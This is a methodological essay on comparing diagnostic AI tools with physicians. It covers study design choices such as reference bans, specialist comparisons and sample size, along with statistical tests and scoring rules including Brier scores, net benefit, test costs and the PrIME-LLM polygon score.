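In their 2025 study, Nori and colleagues barred physicians from using search engines, language models and other online sources. They did so because the journal's cases are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching for the patient's symptoms, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the study denied physicians textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which are core parts of modern practice. The objection is fair, because patients are more interested in what physicians can find out with those resources than in what they know unaided. A ban on references would suit a study of physicians' knowledge.

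Microsoft's later study tested physicians both ways. It appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 under the preprint's title (Yildirim, 2026, *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*). *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the results that Microsoft announced with the study. The table lists them alongside the 2025 results.

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead in points |
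|---|---|---|---|
| CPC cases, 2025, no references | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| CPC cases, 2026, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| CPC cases, 2026, textbooks and internet | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Letting physicians use references cut the tool's lead on CPC cases from 61 points to 47, so the ban on references had accounted for a little under a quarter of the lead. The tool was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references, but Reuters reported it as "more than twice as accurate" as physicians who had them. If any physicians found the published case itself while searching, ordinary use of references helped less than these figures suggest.

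The effect was similar in the AMIE trial, where physicians' top-10 accuracy was 33.6% without help and 44.4% with search engines. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), whose supplement tabulates eight comparisons of physicians with AI, gives 44.4% as the human result without mentioning the search engines. Using the 33.6% figure instead would make AMIE's lead about 11 points larger.

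On the emergency cases, which came from a large database of hospital admissions, the tool was 1.7 times as accurate as the physicians. The tool scored almost the same as it had on the CPC cases, but the physicians scored higher than in either CPC test.

### Specialists and teams

Letting physicians use the internet answers only part of the objection. A generalist would usually refer one of these patients to someone else. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the company's post on the 2025 results, describes the cases as often requiring several specialists. The 2026 comparison still used individual physicians, and EconoTimes points out that it did not include specialist teams.

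Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because the cases cover so many fields of medicine, but they concede that it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master them all. In their example of an undiagnosed cancer, the primary care physician's job is to suspect cancer and choose the right oncologist, who then runs the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. Scoring the primary care physician on the final diagnosis doesn't measure how well they do that job.

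They leave open whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with teams like those in a hospital. But they argue that the comparison with generalists matters for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places, who may have no specialist to refer patients to. This is a good argument for a narrower claim, since a tool that outperforms a lone generalist could be very useful in such a clinic and add little in a large teaching hospital.

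A tool's lead over a team of physicians depends on how well referral works. Suppose generalists with references diagnose 36 of 100 patients themselves and send 80% of the other 64 to the right specialist, and that specialists diagnose three-quarters of the patients they receive. Together, the physicians would diagnose about 74 patients. A tool that diagnosed 83 would lead the team by 9 percentage points, compared with 47 for the generalists alone.

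Comparing a tool fairly with the team that treated the patient is hard in CPC cases, because the hospital's final diagnosis is also the reference standard, so the team would score 100%. Researchers would have to score the opinion the team held before the decisive test result, roughly as Miller and colleagues did when they found INTERNIST-1 less accurate than the hospital's clinicians.

### Experience and the form of the information

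More experienced physicians are usually harder for a tool to outperform. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with attending physicians, who have finished their training, and with residents, who have not. On 20 teaching cases, graders gave a perfect score for written reasoning to 28 of 80 answers from attending physicians (35%), 16 of 72 from residents (22%), and 78 of 80 from the model (98%). The model's lead over residents was therefore 13 percentage points larger than its lead over attending physicians, although with so few answers, some of that difference could be due to chance.

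The next table shows how widely physicians' scores vary between studies. The figures come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

| Physicians | Cases | What counted as correct | Physicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 internists, with search engines | 302 written CPC cases | In first ten | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| 20 primary care physicians | 159 scenarios, text chat with actors | First suggestion | 66% | 78% |
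| 19 primary care physicians | Text chat with actors, plus skin images, heart tracings and documents | In first three | 68% | 80% |
| 10 physicians from internal medicine, radiology and blood cancer | 311 hospital records from a set with eight diagnoses | Diagnosis correct | 78.1% | 87.8% |

Primary care physicians put the right diagnosis first in 66% of the consultations with actors. The physicians in Microsoft's study, most of whom also worked in primary care, correctly diagnosed 20% of CPC cases. The cases with actors were much easier, and the two studies used different scoring rules, so the gap probably overstates any difference in skill between the two groups.

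Text chat puts physicians at a disadvantage that isn't reflected in these percentages. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes text chat as unfamiliar to the physicians who consulted with actors, and they could not examine the patient or see how the patient looked. A language model always works with text, so the format doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Physicians had the same disadvantage with Microsoft's gatekeeper, which they had to question by typing.

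Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which gave both sides only text. They note that clinicians constantly use other information, such as a patient's level of distress and medical images. None of these studies measured how many points physicians lose by working from text. Researchers could measure this by having the same physicians see half of a group of patients in person and read about the other half.

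Microsoft's next study should be closer to ordinary practice. According to EconoTimes, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO, while physicians evaluate the same patients independently. Reuters reports that the study will test how well the tool triages people in the emergency waiting room.

### Two physicians and 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues had already compared a language model with physicians on real emergency patients from the same hospital. They picked 76 patients at random and took the text of each patient's record at three stages: triage on arrival, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians each gave up to five possible diagnoses at every stage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes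 one case in which the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, explained the patient's illness.

Two other attending physicians graded the lists on the Bond scale without knowing who had written them. A score of 4 (very close) or 5 (exact) counted as correct. The patient numbers in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
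|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Physician 1's accuracy rose by 24 points between triage and admission, with the same patients and the same rule for a match. This gain from the extra information was larger than the gap in accuracy between o1 and either physician at any stage.

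The size of o1's lead depends on which physician it is compared with. Against Physician 1, the lead fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission. Against Physician 2, it rose from 13 to 15 and then fell to nine. A study with only Physician 1 would have shown o1 and physicians about equal by admission, while one with only Physician 2 would have shown a clear lead throughout.

Both physicians were internists giving a second opinion from the record. Emergency physicians might have done better at triage, since they make such judgments every day. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency department decisions are often about which patients need care first, where to send them and what to do immediately, with the exact diagnosis left for later. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

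The researchers scored every list against the "true diagnosis", but the article's main text does not describe how they established it. If they used the treating doctors' final diagnosis, as studies of hospital patients often do, mistakes in it could affect the comparison at admission, where o1 was only two patients ahead of Physician 1.

The blinding worked for most of the lists. Asked whether a human or an AI had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of them. The other gave that answer for 83.6% and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, the second grader was right about nine times in ten when guessing. That grader could therefore have favored the humans or the AI on about a sixth of the lists, though nothing suggests it happened. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of lists, so the exact accuracy percentages also depend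 on how the study combined their scores.

### Experts and non-experts in earlier studies

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, Takita and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies and found that generative AI had an average diagnostic accuracy of 52.1%. There was no significant difference in accuracy between AI and physicians overall, or between AI and non-experts. Expert physicians were significantly more accurate than AI, by about 16 percentage points.

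All physicians together were an estimated 9.9 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 points behind to 22 points ahead. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with both a tie and a large advantage for physicians.

The review covers studies published up to June 2024, most of which tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. That was before the release of o1, o3 and other models that work through a problem at length before answering, so its averages are weak evidence about the tools of 2026. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because the set of test cases was small or the model might have seen the cases in training.

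The difference between experts and non-experts is more likely to still hold than the averages are. The same tool could therefore match one group of physicians and be less accurate than another, and a newer tool that beats generalists by a modest margin may still trail specialists in their own field. Whether this is also true of MAI-DxO, which has a much larger lead, has not been tested.

### Comparing answers to the same cases

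With 76 patients, even a single accuracy figure is imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

The standard error of o1's 67.1% at triage is √(0.671 × 0.329 ÷ 76), or 5.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 78%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable in small samples, gives 56% to 77% for o1 and 44% to 66% for Physician 1, who scored 55.3%.

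The overlap between these intervals does not settle whether o1 was better. Both diagnosed the same 76 patients, so only the patients whom one got right and the other got wrong can show which is more accurate.

McNemar's test uses only the patients whom either the tool or the physician, but not both, diagnosed correctly. Let b be the number that only the tool got right and c the number that only the physician got right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these b + c patients is equally likely to be in either group, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these patients did.

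At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than Physician 1, so b − c is 9. But the published percentages don't determine b and c themselves, and the p-value can vary greatly:

| Only o1 right | Only Physician 1 right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 34 | 25 | 0.30 |

In all three rows, o1 scores 67.1% and the physician 55.3%. In the top row, o1 correctly diagnosed every patient the physician did and nine more, which would be strong evidence that it was better on patients like these. In the bottom row, they disagreed about most patients, so a nine-patient difference could easily be chance. A test that treated the results as coming from two separate groups of patients would give a p-value of about 0.13 in every row.

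Researchers should therefore publish b and c along with the percentages. The two numbers also show whether the tool and the physician make different mistakes. In the bottom row, Physician 1 correctly diagnosed 25 patients whom the tool misdiagnosed, so replacing the physician with the tool would lose those correct diagnoses.

Brodeur and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 CPC cases. They found that o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 (p = 0.015). With the usual continuity correction, these results are consistent with 14 cases that only o1-preview got right and three that only GPT-4 got right. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two models differed, so the p-value was based on about 17 of the 70 cases.

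The MAI-DxO preprint could not have paired its main figures in this way, because the tool's 80% accuracy came from 304 cases and the physicians' 20% from 56. The mismatch in cases hardly matters when the gap is 60 points, but if it were 5 or 10, researchers would need to restrict the tool's results to the cases that the physicians also diagnosed.

### Physicians and cases are both samples

McNemar's test can show that o1 was more accurate than Physician 1 on patients like those in the study, but not that o1 is more accurate than physicians in general, because Physician 1 is only one person. With more patients, the study would estimate Physician 1's accuracy more precisely but would still provide no information about other physicians.

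Two physicians are hardly better than one for estimating how accurate physicians are in general. At triage the two scored 55.3% and 50.0%, an average of 52.6%. If we treat these scores as a random sample from a larger group of physicians, the standard 95% confidence interval for the group's average is 19% to 86%. The interval is so wide because two scores are almost useless for estimating how much physicians differ. These two might be close because all physicians score similarly or just by chance.

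Studies with more physicians show large differences between them. Doctorina's lead over eight individual physicians ranged from 7 to 47 points, so a study with only two of them could have found a modest advantage or a large one, depending on which two it included.

An average score for physicians has three sources of error. Some physicians are more skilled than others, some cases are easier than others, and a given physician may happen to get a given case right or wrong. If every physician diagnoses every case, the squared standard error of the average is:

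(variance between physicians ÷ number of physicians) + (variance between cases ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variance ÷ number of answers)

Adding physicians or cases reduces only the corresponding term. The table shows the margin of error if physicians' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difficulty of the cases has a standard deviation of 25 points, and the average accuracy is 52.6%, as at triage.

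| Physicians | Cases | Answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 152 | ±14 points |
| 2 | 760 | 1,520 | ±11 points |
| 20 | 76 | 1,520 | ±7 points |

Using ten times as many physicians would halve the margin of error of 14 points, while using ten times as many cases would require the same number of answers and reduce it only to 11. Comparing the physicians with a tool on the same cases cancels out some of the variation in difficulty, so the number of physicians matters even more.

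The same assumptions help in judging Carvalho and colleagues' objection that 21 physicians are too few for broad conclusions. Microsoft's physicians gave 764 answers in 2025. If these were treated as unrelated, the margin of error around the physicians' 20% accuracy would be about 3 points. Allowing for differences among physicians and among cases raises it to about 8, still far smaller than MAI-DxO's 60-point lead. The sample was large enough to establish that MAI-DxO beats generalists like these on cases like these, but it included no specialists, and recruiting more generalists would not have fixed that.

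In practice, researchers do not know the variances in advance and estimate them from the answers with a mixed-effects model. For yes-or-no results, a common version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + tool's advantage + physician's skill + case's ease

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of being right. The model gives each physician and each case its own adjustment, assumes that each set of adjustments follows a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of both curves. The interval for the tool's advantage then accounts for the different results that other physicians and cases would have given. A model with adjustments only for cases does not account for new physicians, so readers need to know which adjustments the researchers used.

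Brodeur and colleagues used a mixed-effects model for their emergency patients and found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. The comparison involved two physicians, whose results they report separately.

Another of their experiments had the opposite imbalance, with many physicians and very few cases. They gave o1-preview six never-released cases derived from the study by Berner and colleagues, and compared its answers with physicians' answers from an earlier trial. The model's median score for diagnostic reasoning was 97%. The median was 74% for the 25 physicians who used ordinary reference materials, who completed 119 cases between them.

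The mixed-effects model put o1-preview's advantage at 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists only the two medians, without an interval, which makes the gap look more certain than it is. The interval is wide despite the 119 answers because they covered only six cases, and a different six might have suited the physicians better.

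### What STARD-AI asks authors to report

Readers can take the choice of physicians into account only if the researchers describe it. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends Bossuyt and colleagues' checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies to studies in which the test is an AI system, with 18 new or modified items. Sounderajah and colleagues, who led the work, ask researchers to describe where their data came from and how they prepared it, what the AI system was and how they evaluated it, and what they did about bias and fairness, such as checking whether accuracy differs between groups of patients.

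The original checklist's requirements still apply. Authors should describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it, state what information was available to the people who read the results, explain how they chose the sample size, and give a confidence interval for every accuracy figure.

When a study compares a tool with physicians, the physicians serve as a second test. To repeat the study, other researchers need to know how many physicians took part, their specialties and experience, how the study recruited them, what they could look up, how long they spent, and how many cases each diagnosed. The MAI-DxO preprint gives most of these details for its 21 generalists, so readers could see at once that the physicians had worked without references.

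## Scores that use probability, harm, cost or several skills

Top-k accuracy gives a hesitant correct answer the same credit as a confident one, and penalizes missing a cold as much as missing a heart attack. It also does not account for the tests a patient went through to get the diagnosis. Other scores include these factors, but they require information that studies often lack, or judgments about how much each factor matters.

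### Scoring probabilities

Suppose a group of patients have the same symptoms, and four diseases could explain them. One tool gives the first disease a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Another tool gives the four diseases 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the same disease first, so they have the same top-1 accuracy. But a doctor might start treatment after seeing 90%, and would probably order more tests after seeing 40%.

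A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the diagnoses it rates 90% likely should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually group diagnoses by stated probability, find the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated tool.

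The Brier score and the logarithmic score measure the quality of each set of probabilities directly. For one patient:

Brier score = sum over all diseases of (probability − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the true disease)

The outcome is 1 for the disease the patient has and 0 for the others. Lower is better on both scores. If the patient has the first disease, the confident tool's Brier score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and the cautious tool's is 0.50. If the patient has the second disease, the confident tool scores 1.62 and the cautious tool 0.70. The table shows the average scores as the share of patients with the first disease varies and the rest have the second.

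| Patients with the first disease | Brier: confident / cautious | Logarithmic: confident / cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 / 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 1.03 |
| 50% | 0.82 / 0.60 | 1.20 / 1.06 |

The confident tool is clearly better when its 90% estimate for the first disease is accurate, and clearly worse when that disease is present only half the time. When the disease is present 60% of the time, the two scores rank the tools differently. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true disease, while the Brier score also depends on how the tool divided the remaining probability among the other diseases.

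The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a tool that assigns the true disease a probability of zero. This is a practical problem for diagnostic tools because a list of ten diseases whose probabilities add up to 100% gives zero to every other disease. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) notes that probabilities over listed options do not explicitly allow for the correct answer being missing from the list. Researchers can fix this by adding an entry for "something else".

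### Why honest probabilities score best

Both scores are "proper", which means that stating the probability you actually believe gives you the best expected score. The proof is short for a single yes-or-no question. Suppose a physician believes that a disease has probability q but states p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the patient has the disease and p² if not, so the physician expects:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

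The physician controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. A physician who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Some plausible scores reward exaggerated confidence. Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one called confidence-weighted recall in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*. It gives credit equal to the probability placed on the correct diagnosis. Suppose a physician believes that one disease is 70% likely and another 30%. On average, the physician would score 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) by reporting those probabilities, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of the more likely disease.

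Calibration alone is also a poor guide, because a program can be well calibrated without using any information about the patient. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on 135 decisions about what a patient should do next: give more information, care for themselves, see a doctor or get urgent care. A baseline that used the same probabilities for every patient, based on how often each action had been correct in earlier cases, had a calibration error of 0.009. The models' errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.317.

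The ranking of Jev, a model designed to return probabilities, depended on the measure. It came fourth of the five at choosing the right action but had the best Brier score, 0.610, compared with 0.730 for the fixed baseline, which ignores the patient. Its logarithmic score of 1.371 was slightly worse than the baseline's 1.347, probably because it sometimes gave the right action a very low probability.

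The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so two tools can reach the same score in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports nearly equal Brier scores for the top diagnoses of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth (0.104 and 0.109), although Claude's calibration error was three times as large (0.25 against 0.08). Claude must therefore have been right more often or been better at giving its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Researchers can often repair poor calibration by adjusting the stated probabilities, but this cannot make a tool's top diagnosis right more often.

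The adjustment may work only for the kind of case it was based on. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* found that Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but overconfident on diagnostic vignettes, of which there were only 52.

### Physicians' probabilities

Comparing a tool with physicians on these scores requires probabilities from both, and physicians seldom write them down. When asked, they often give inaccurate ones. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. For a patient with signs of pneumonia, the median estimate before any test was 80%, while the research evidence supported 25% to 42%. Another question was about a disease that affects one person in 1,000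 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer for the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%.

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to GPT-4 100 times. Its average error was smaller than the clinicians' before testing and after negative results. After positive results, GPT-4 did better than the clinicians on two questions, about the same on two and worse on one. The question it did worse on described a man with bacteria in his urine but no infection that needed treatment. GPT-4's median estimate of the chance of an infection was 90%, the clinicians' was 80%, and the evidence supported 8% at most.

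Clinicians who gave these estimates might still diagnose such patients well. Morgan and colleagues concluded that many practitioners are unaccustomed to using probability, and a physician can choose the right test without estimating one. A poor Brier score may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with probability as well as poor judgment. Diagnostic software and language models can produce probabilities, but these may also be unreliable. Ada's probabilities were often higher for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), which asks language models to divide 100% among four diagnoses, found that several gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable ones.

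In the study by Hassanein and colleagues, two specialists and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5 each gave up to three diagnoses, with probabilities, for 300 patients with mouth lesions. The study is unusual because both the specialists and the model gave probabilities. Biopsies provided the reference standard. The table shows the results for Gemini's best prompt.

| | Specialists | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 61% | 55% |
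| Top-3 accuracy | 76% | 82% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.238 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.252 | 0.247 |

Gemini had higher top-3 accuracy, while the specialists had higher top-1 accuracy and a better (lower) Brier score. This version of the Brier score uses only the probability given to the first diagnosis. If Gemini had given a probability of 55% every time, it would have scored 0.248, so varying its probabilities made almost no difference to its score. The specialists would have scored 0.238 by always giving 61%. They scored 0.152, so they had some idea of when they were right.

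The researchers averaged the specialists' two sets of probabilities, which tends to cancel out individual errors, so the comparison favored the specialists in one respect. The statistical tests do not fit the reported sample. Gemini's accuracy differed by 6 percentage points between two prompts, or 18 of 300 patients, but the counts used in the test give a difference of only two patients, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

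### Weighting errors by harm

An aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and it can kill within hours. Most viral illnesses pass without treatment. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have a dissection and 95 have a viral illness. Tool A correctly diagnoses 93 of the viral illnesses and one dissection, for an accuracy of 94%. Tool B correctly diagnoses 85 of the viral illnesses and all five dissections, for an accuracy of 90%. If missing a dissection is w times as bad as missing a viral illness, Tool A's weighted errors total 2 + 4w and Tool B's total 10. Tool B is therefore better whenever w is above 2, and few patients would choose a weight of 2 or less.

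*Aletheia* (2026), which describes a tool for clinics with few resources, split probability scores by severity and found that calibration was worst for critical conditions, where a misleading probability could do the most harm.

Weights for missed diseases do not account for false alarms. With a high enough weight, a tool could do well by suggesting dissection to everyone with chest pain, and all of them might then get a scan. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure that includes both kinds of error, called net benefit:

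net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a physician would act. A physician who would order a scan for a 2% chance of dissection accepts 49 unnecessary scans to find one dissection. Each unnecessary scan therefore offsets 1/49 of the benefit of finding one dissection.

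Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a dissection. A sensitive tool flags nine of them and 200 other patients. A selective tool flags six of them and 20 other patients. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients, measured in dissections found.

| Threshold | Sensitive tool | Selective tool | Scan everyone | Scan nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 5.6 | −10.2 | 0 |
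| 5% | −1.5 | 4.9 | −42.1 | 0 |

The sensitive tool is better than the selective tool at thresholds below about 1.6% and worse at higher ones. At a threshold of 5%, it is also worse than scanning nobody. Scanning nobody has the highest ordinary accuracy, at 99%, followed by the selective tool at 97.6% and the sensitive tool at 79.9%.

Net benefit works best for one disease and one decision. A differential diagnosis with 20 diseases would need a threshold for each, and adding up the results could count the same scan several times if it checks for several diseases. *Using value of information to guide evaluation of decision supports* suggests concentrating on "actionable" diagnoses. It measures actionability as the expected value of rapid treatment minus that of delayed treatment or none. For a 64-year-old man with severe chest pain, the diagnoses it lists as highly actionable include a heart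 attack, a clot in the lung and a dissection.

### Who sets the weights

Evidence on deaths and complications can show how much a delay harms patients, but not how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to prevent one death. A patient who has already had several scans may want a higher threshold for scanning than one whose father died of a dissection. A hospital with one scanner also has to consider the other patients waiting for it.

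Physicians' thresholds are hard to infer from their decisions because physicians misjudge probabilities. In the pneumonia case from the survey by Morgan and colleagues, 72.5% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative chest X-ray. Their median estimate of the chance of pneumonia after that result was 50%, while the evidence supported 10% to 19%. It is unclear whether they were willing to treat at a 15% chance of pneumonia or would have prescribed only because they believed the chance was much higher.

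Developers have an interest in which threshold is chosen. In the example above, the sensitive tool's developer would prefer 1% and the selective tool's developer 5%. Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit across a range of thresholds so that readers can use their own. Researchers should still justify the range before they see the results, and involve patients in choosing it.

### Credit for the right next step

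A wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right test. If a patient has staphylococcal endocarditis and the tool suggests the streptococcal kind, a doctor would still take blood cultures, which would identify the bacterium. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* counted only exact matches and acknowledges that this may have undercounted useful answers, since naming the right family of diseases can prompt a referral or genetic test.

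Capture@K, the measure used to evaluate OpenMedicine AI, gives credit for such answers if they would lead a clinician to the deciding test. *Toward Accurate and Actionable Differential Diagnosis with Lean LLM Orchestration* reports that, with K set at 10, the tool captured 99 of 302 cases that physicians missed, down from 109 with K set at 3. Any case the tool captured with K at 3 is still captured with K at 10, so physicians must have captured at least ten of those 109 cases with suggestions below third place.

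Capture@K is closer to what a doctor needs than an exact match is, but someone has to judge what a clinician would have done after reading each suggestion. A busy doctor might ignore the eighth entry even if it points to the right biopsy. Capture@K also gives credit only for the test used in the published case, or the step before it, when another test might have worked as well. It has no penalty for the tests that the other suggestions would prompt, so a tool that listed ten diseases, each requiring a different invasive test, could get full credit if one of the tests was right.

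### Counting the cost of tests

Sequential benchmarks count the tests that a tool or physician orders before committing to a diagnosis. In Microsoft's benchmark, Nori and colleagues estimate the cost of these tests and of physician visits. They point out that earlier studies using the same kind of cases supplied the whole case at the start, so nobody had to decide which test to order or when to stop.

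| System | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The limited-budget version of MAI-DxO and o3 were almost equally accurate, but o3 spent more than three times as much on each patient. Both versions of MAI-DxO were more accurate and cheaper than o3, so they are preferable to it however one weighs accuracy against cost.

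Choosing between the two versions of MAI-DxO does require such a judgment. The several-panel version costs $4,787 more per case and gets 5.6 more cases right per 100, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying to identify a curable cancer, but not a disease that doctors would treat the same way without identifying it. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $3,000 per correct diagnosis for the cheaper version and $8,400 for the several-panel version, but these averages don't show how expensive the additional diagnoses are.

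Dollar costs are also an incomplete measure of burden. Prices vary between hospitals and countries, and a cheap test can be painful or dangerous. The benchmark stops at the diagnosis, so it omits the cost of treating a patient for the wrong disease. A tool that guesses early will look cheap even if it misdiagnoses more patients, so readers have to consider its accuracy as well.

### Five skills in one number

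In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tried to combine several skills in a single score, PrIME-LLM. They tested 21 language models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions on differential diagnosis, diagnostic tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous reasoning. Each model worked through every case three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

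According to Mass General Brigham's press release on the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

These two figures appear to come from different scoring rules. The questions asked models to select every correct option, and the failure rate counts any answer that was not fully correct. A model that found five of six correct diagnoses, or found all six and added a wrong one, failed. The study's accuracy figures must give partial credit, because Peter Attia's *clinical performance of ai models*, a physician's commentary, puts accuracy on differentials at about 75%, which would be impossible with an 80% failure rate under the same rule. HealthDay gives failure rates for both domains:

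| Rule | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | about 75% correct | over 90% correct |
| Fully correct answers only | under 20% correct | over 60% correct |

Differential diagnosis was the weakest domain under either rule, so the study's main finding holds. But the gap is roughly 15 points with partial credit, while the press release's figures suggest a gap of more than 70. The strict rule also lowers scores more on questions with more options. A model that judges each option correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get an eight-option question fully right only 17% of the time. Physicians might also fail most of these questions under this rule, but nobody tested them. Rao and colleagues state that the study was not designed to compare models with clinicians.

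Rao and colleagues switched off reasoning settings wherever a model had one, to test the "base models". Some of the 21 models, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, reason before answering without such a setting. The models they classed as optimized for reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, and the others averaged 0.67. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the other models would perform with reasoning switched on, and even weaker evidence about the newer models of late 2026.

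### Testing the polygon

To calculate PrIME-LLM, the researchers plot a model's accuracy in the five domains on five axes that spread out from a central point. They join the plotted points to make a polygon and divide its area by the area for a model that scores 100% in every domain. Marc Succi, the study's senior author, told Medical Economics in *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the researchers chose the area to reward balanced performance, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one domain.

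The area depends on which domains are next to each other. Two neighboring axes and the line between their points form a triangle, whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies. If the axes are evenly spaced, as they normally are in such a plot, the formula for accuracies a, b, c, d and e, in order around the plot, is:

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

The next table applies it to three sets of accuracies with the same average.

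| Accuracies in order around the plot | Average | Polygon score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.62 in every domain | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Moving one weak domain away from the other lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.31, although the model's abilities don't change. When its weak domains are side by side, the uneven model scores higher than the perfectly balanced one, even though the measure is meant to favor balance.

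This flaw probably made little difference to the published results, because the models' accuracies were much closer together. For accuracies of 75%, 80%, 92%, 88% and 90%, roughly those reported, the polygon score is 0.72, and reordering the axes changes it by less than half a percentage point. But 0.72 is also the square of the average accuracy, 0.85, so the score does not penalize the weak differential diagnosis.

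Squaring also explains most of the "wider separation" that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of PrIME-LLM. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring those figures gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the published PrIME-LLM range of 0.64 to 0.78. Overall accuracy and PrIME-LLM ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so PrIME-LLM adds little information about which model is better.

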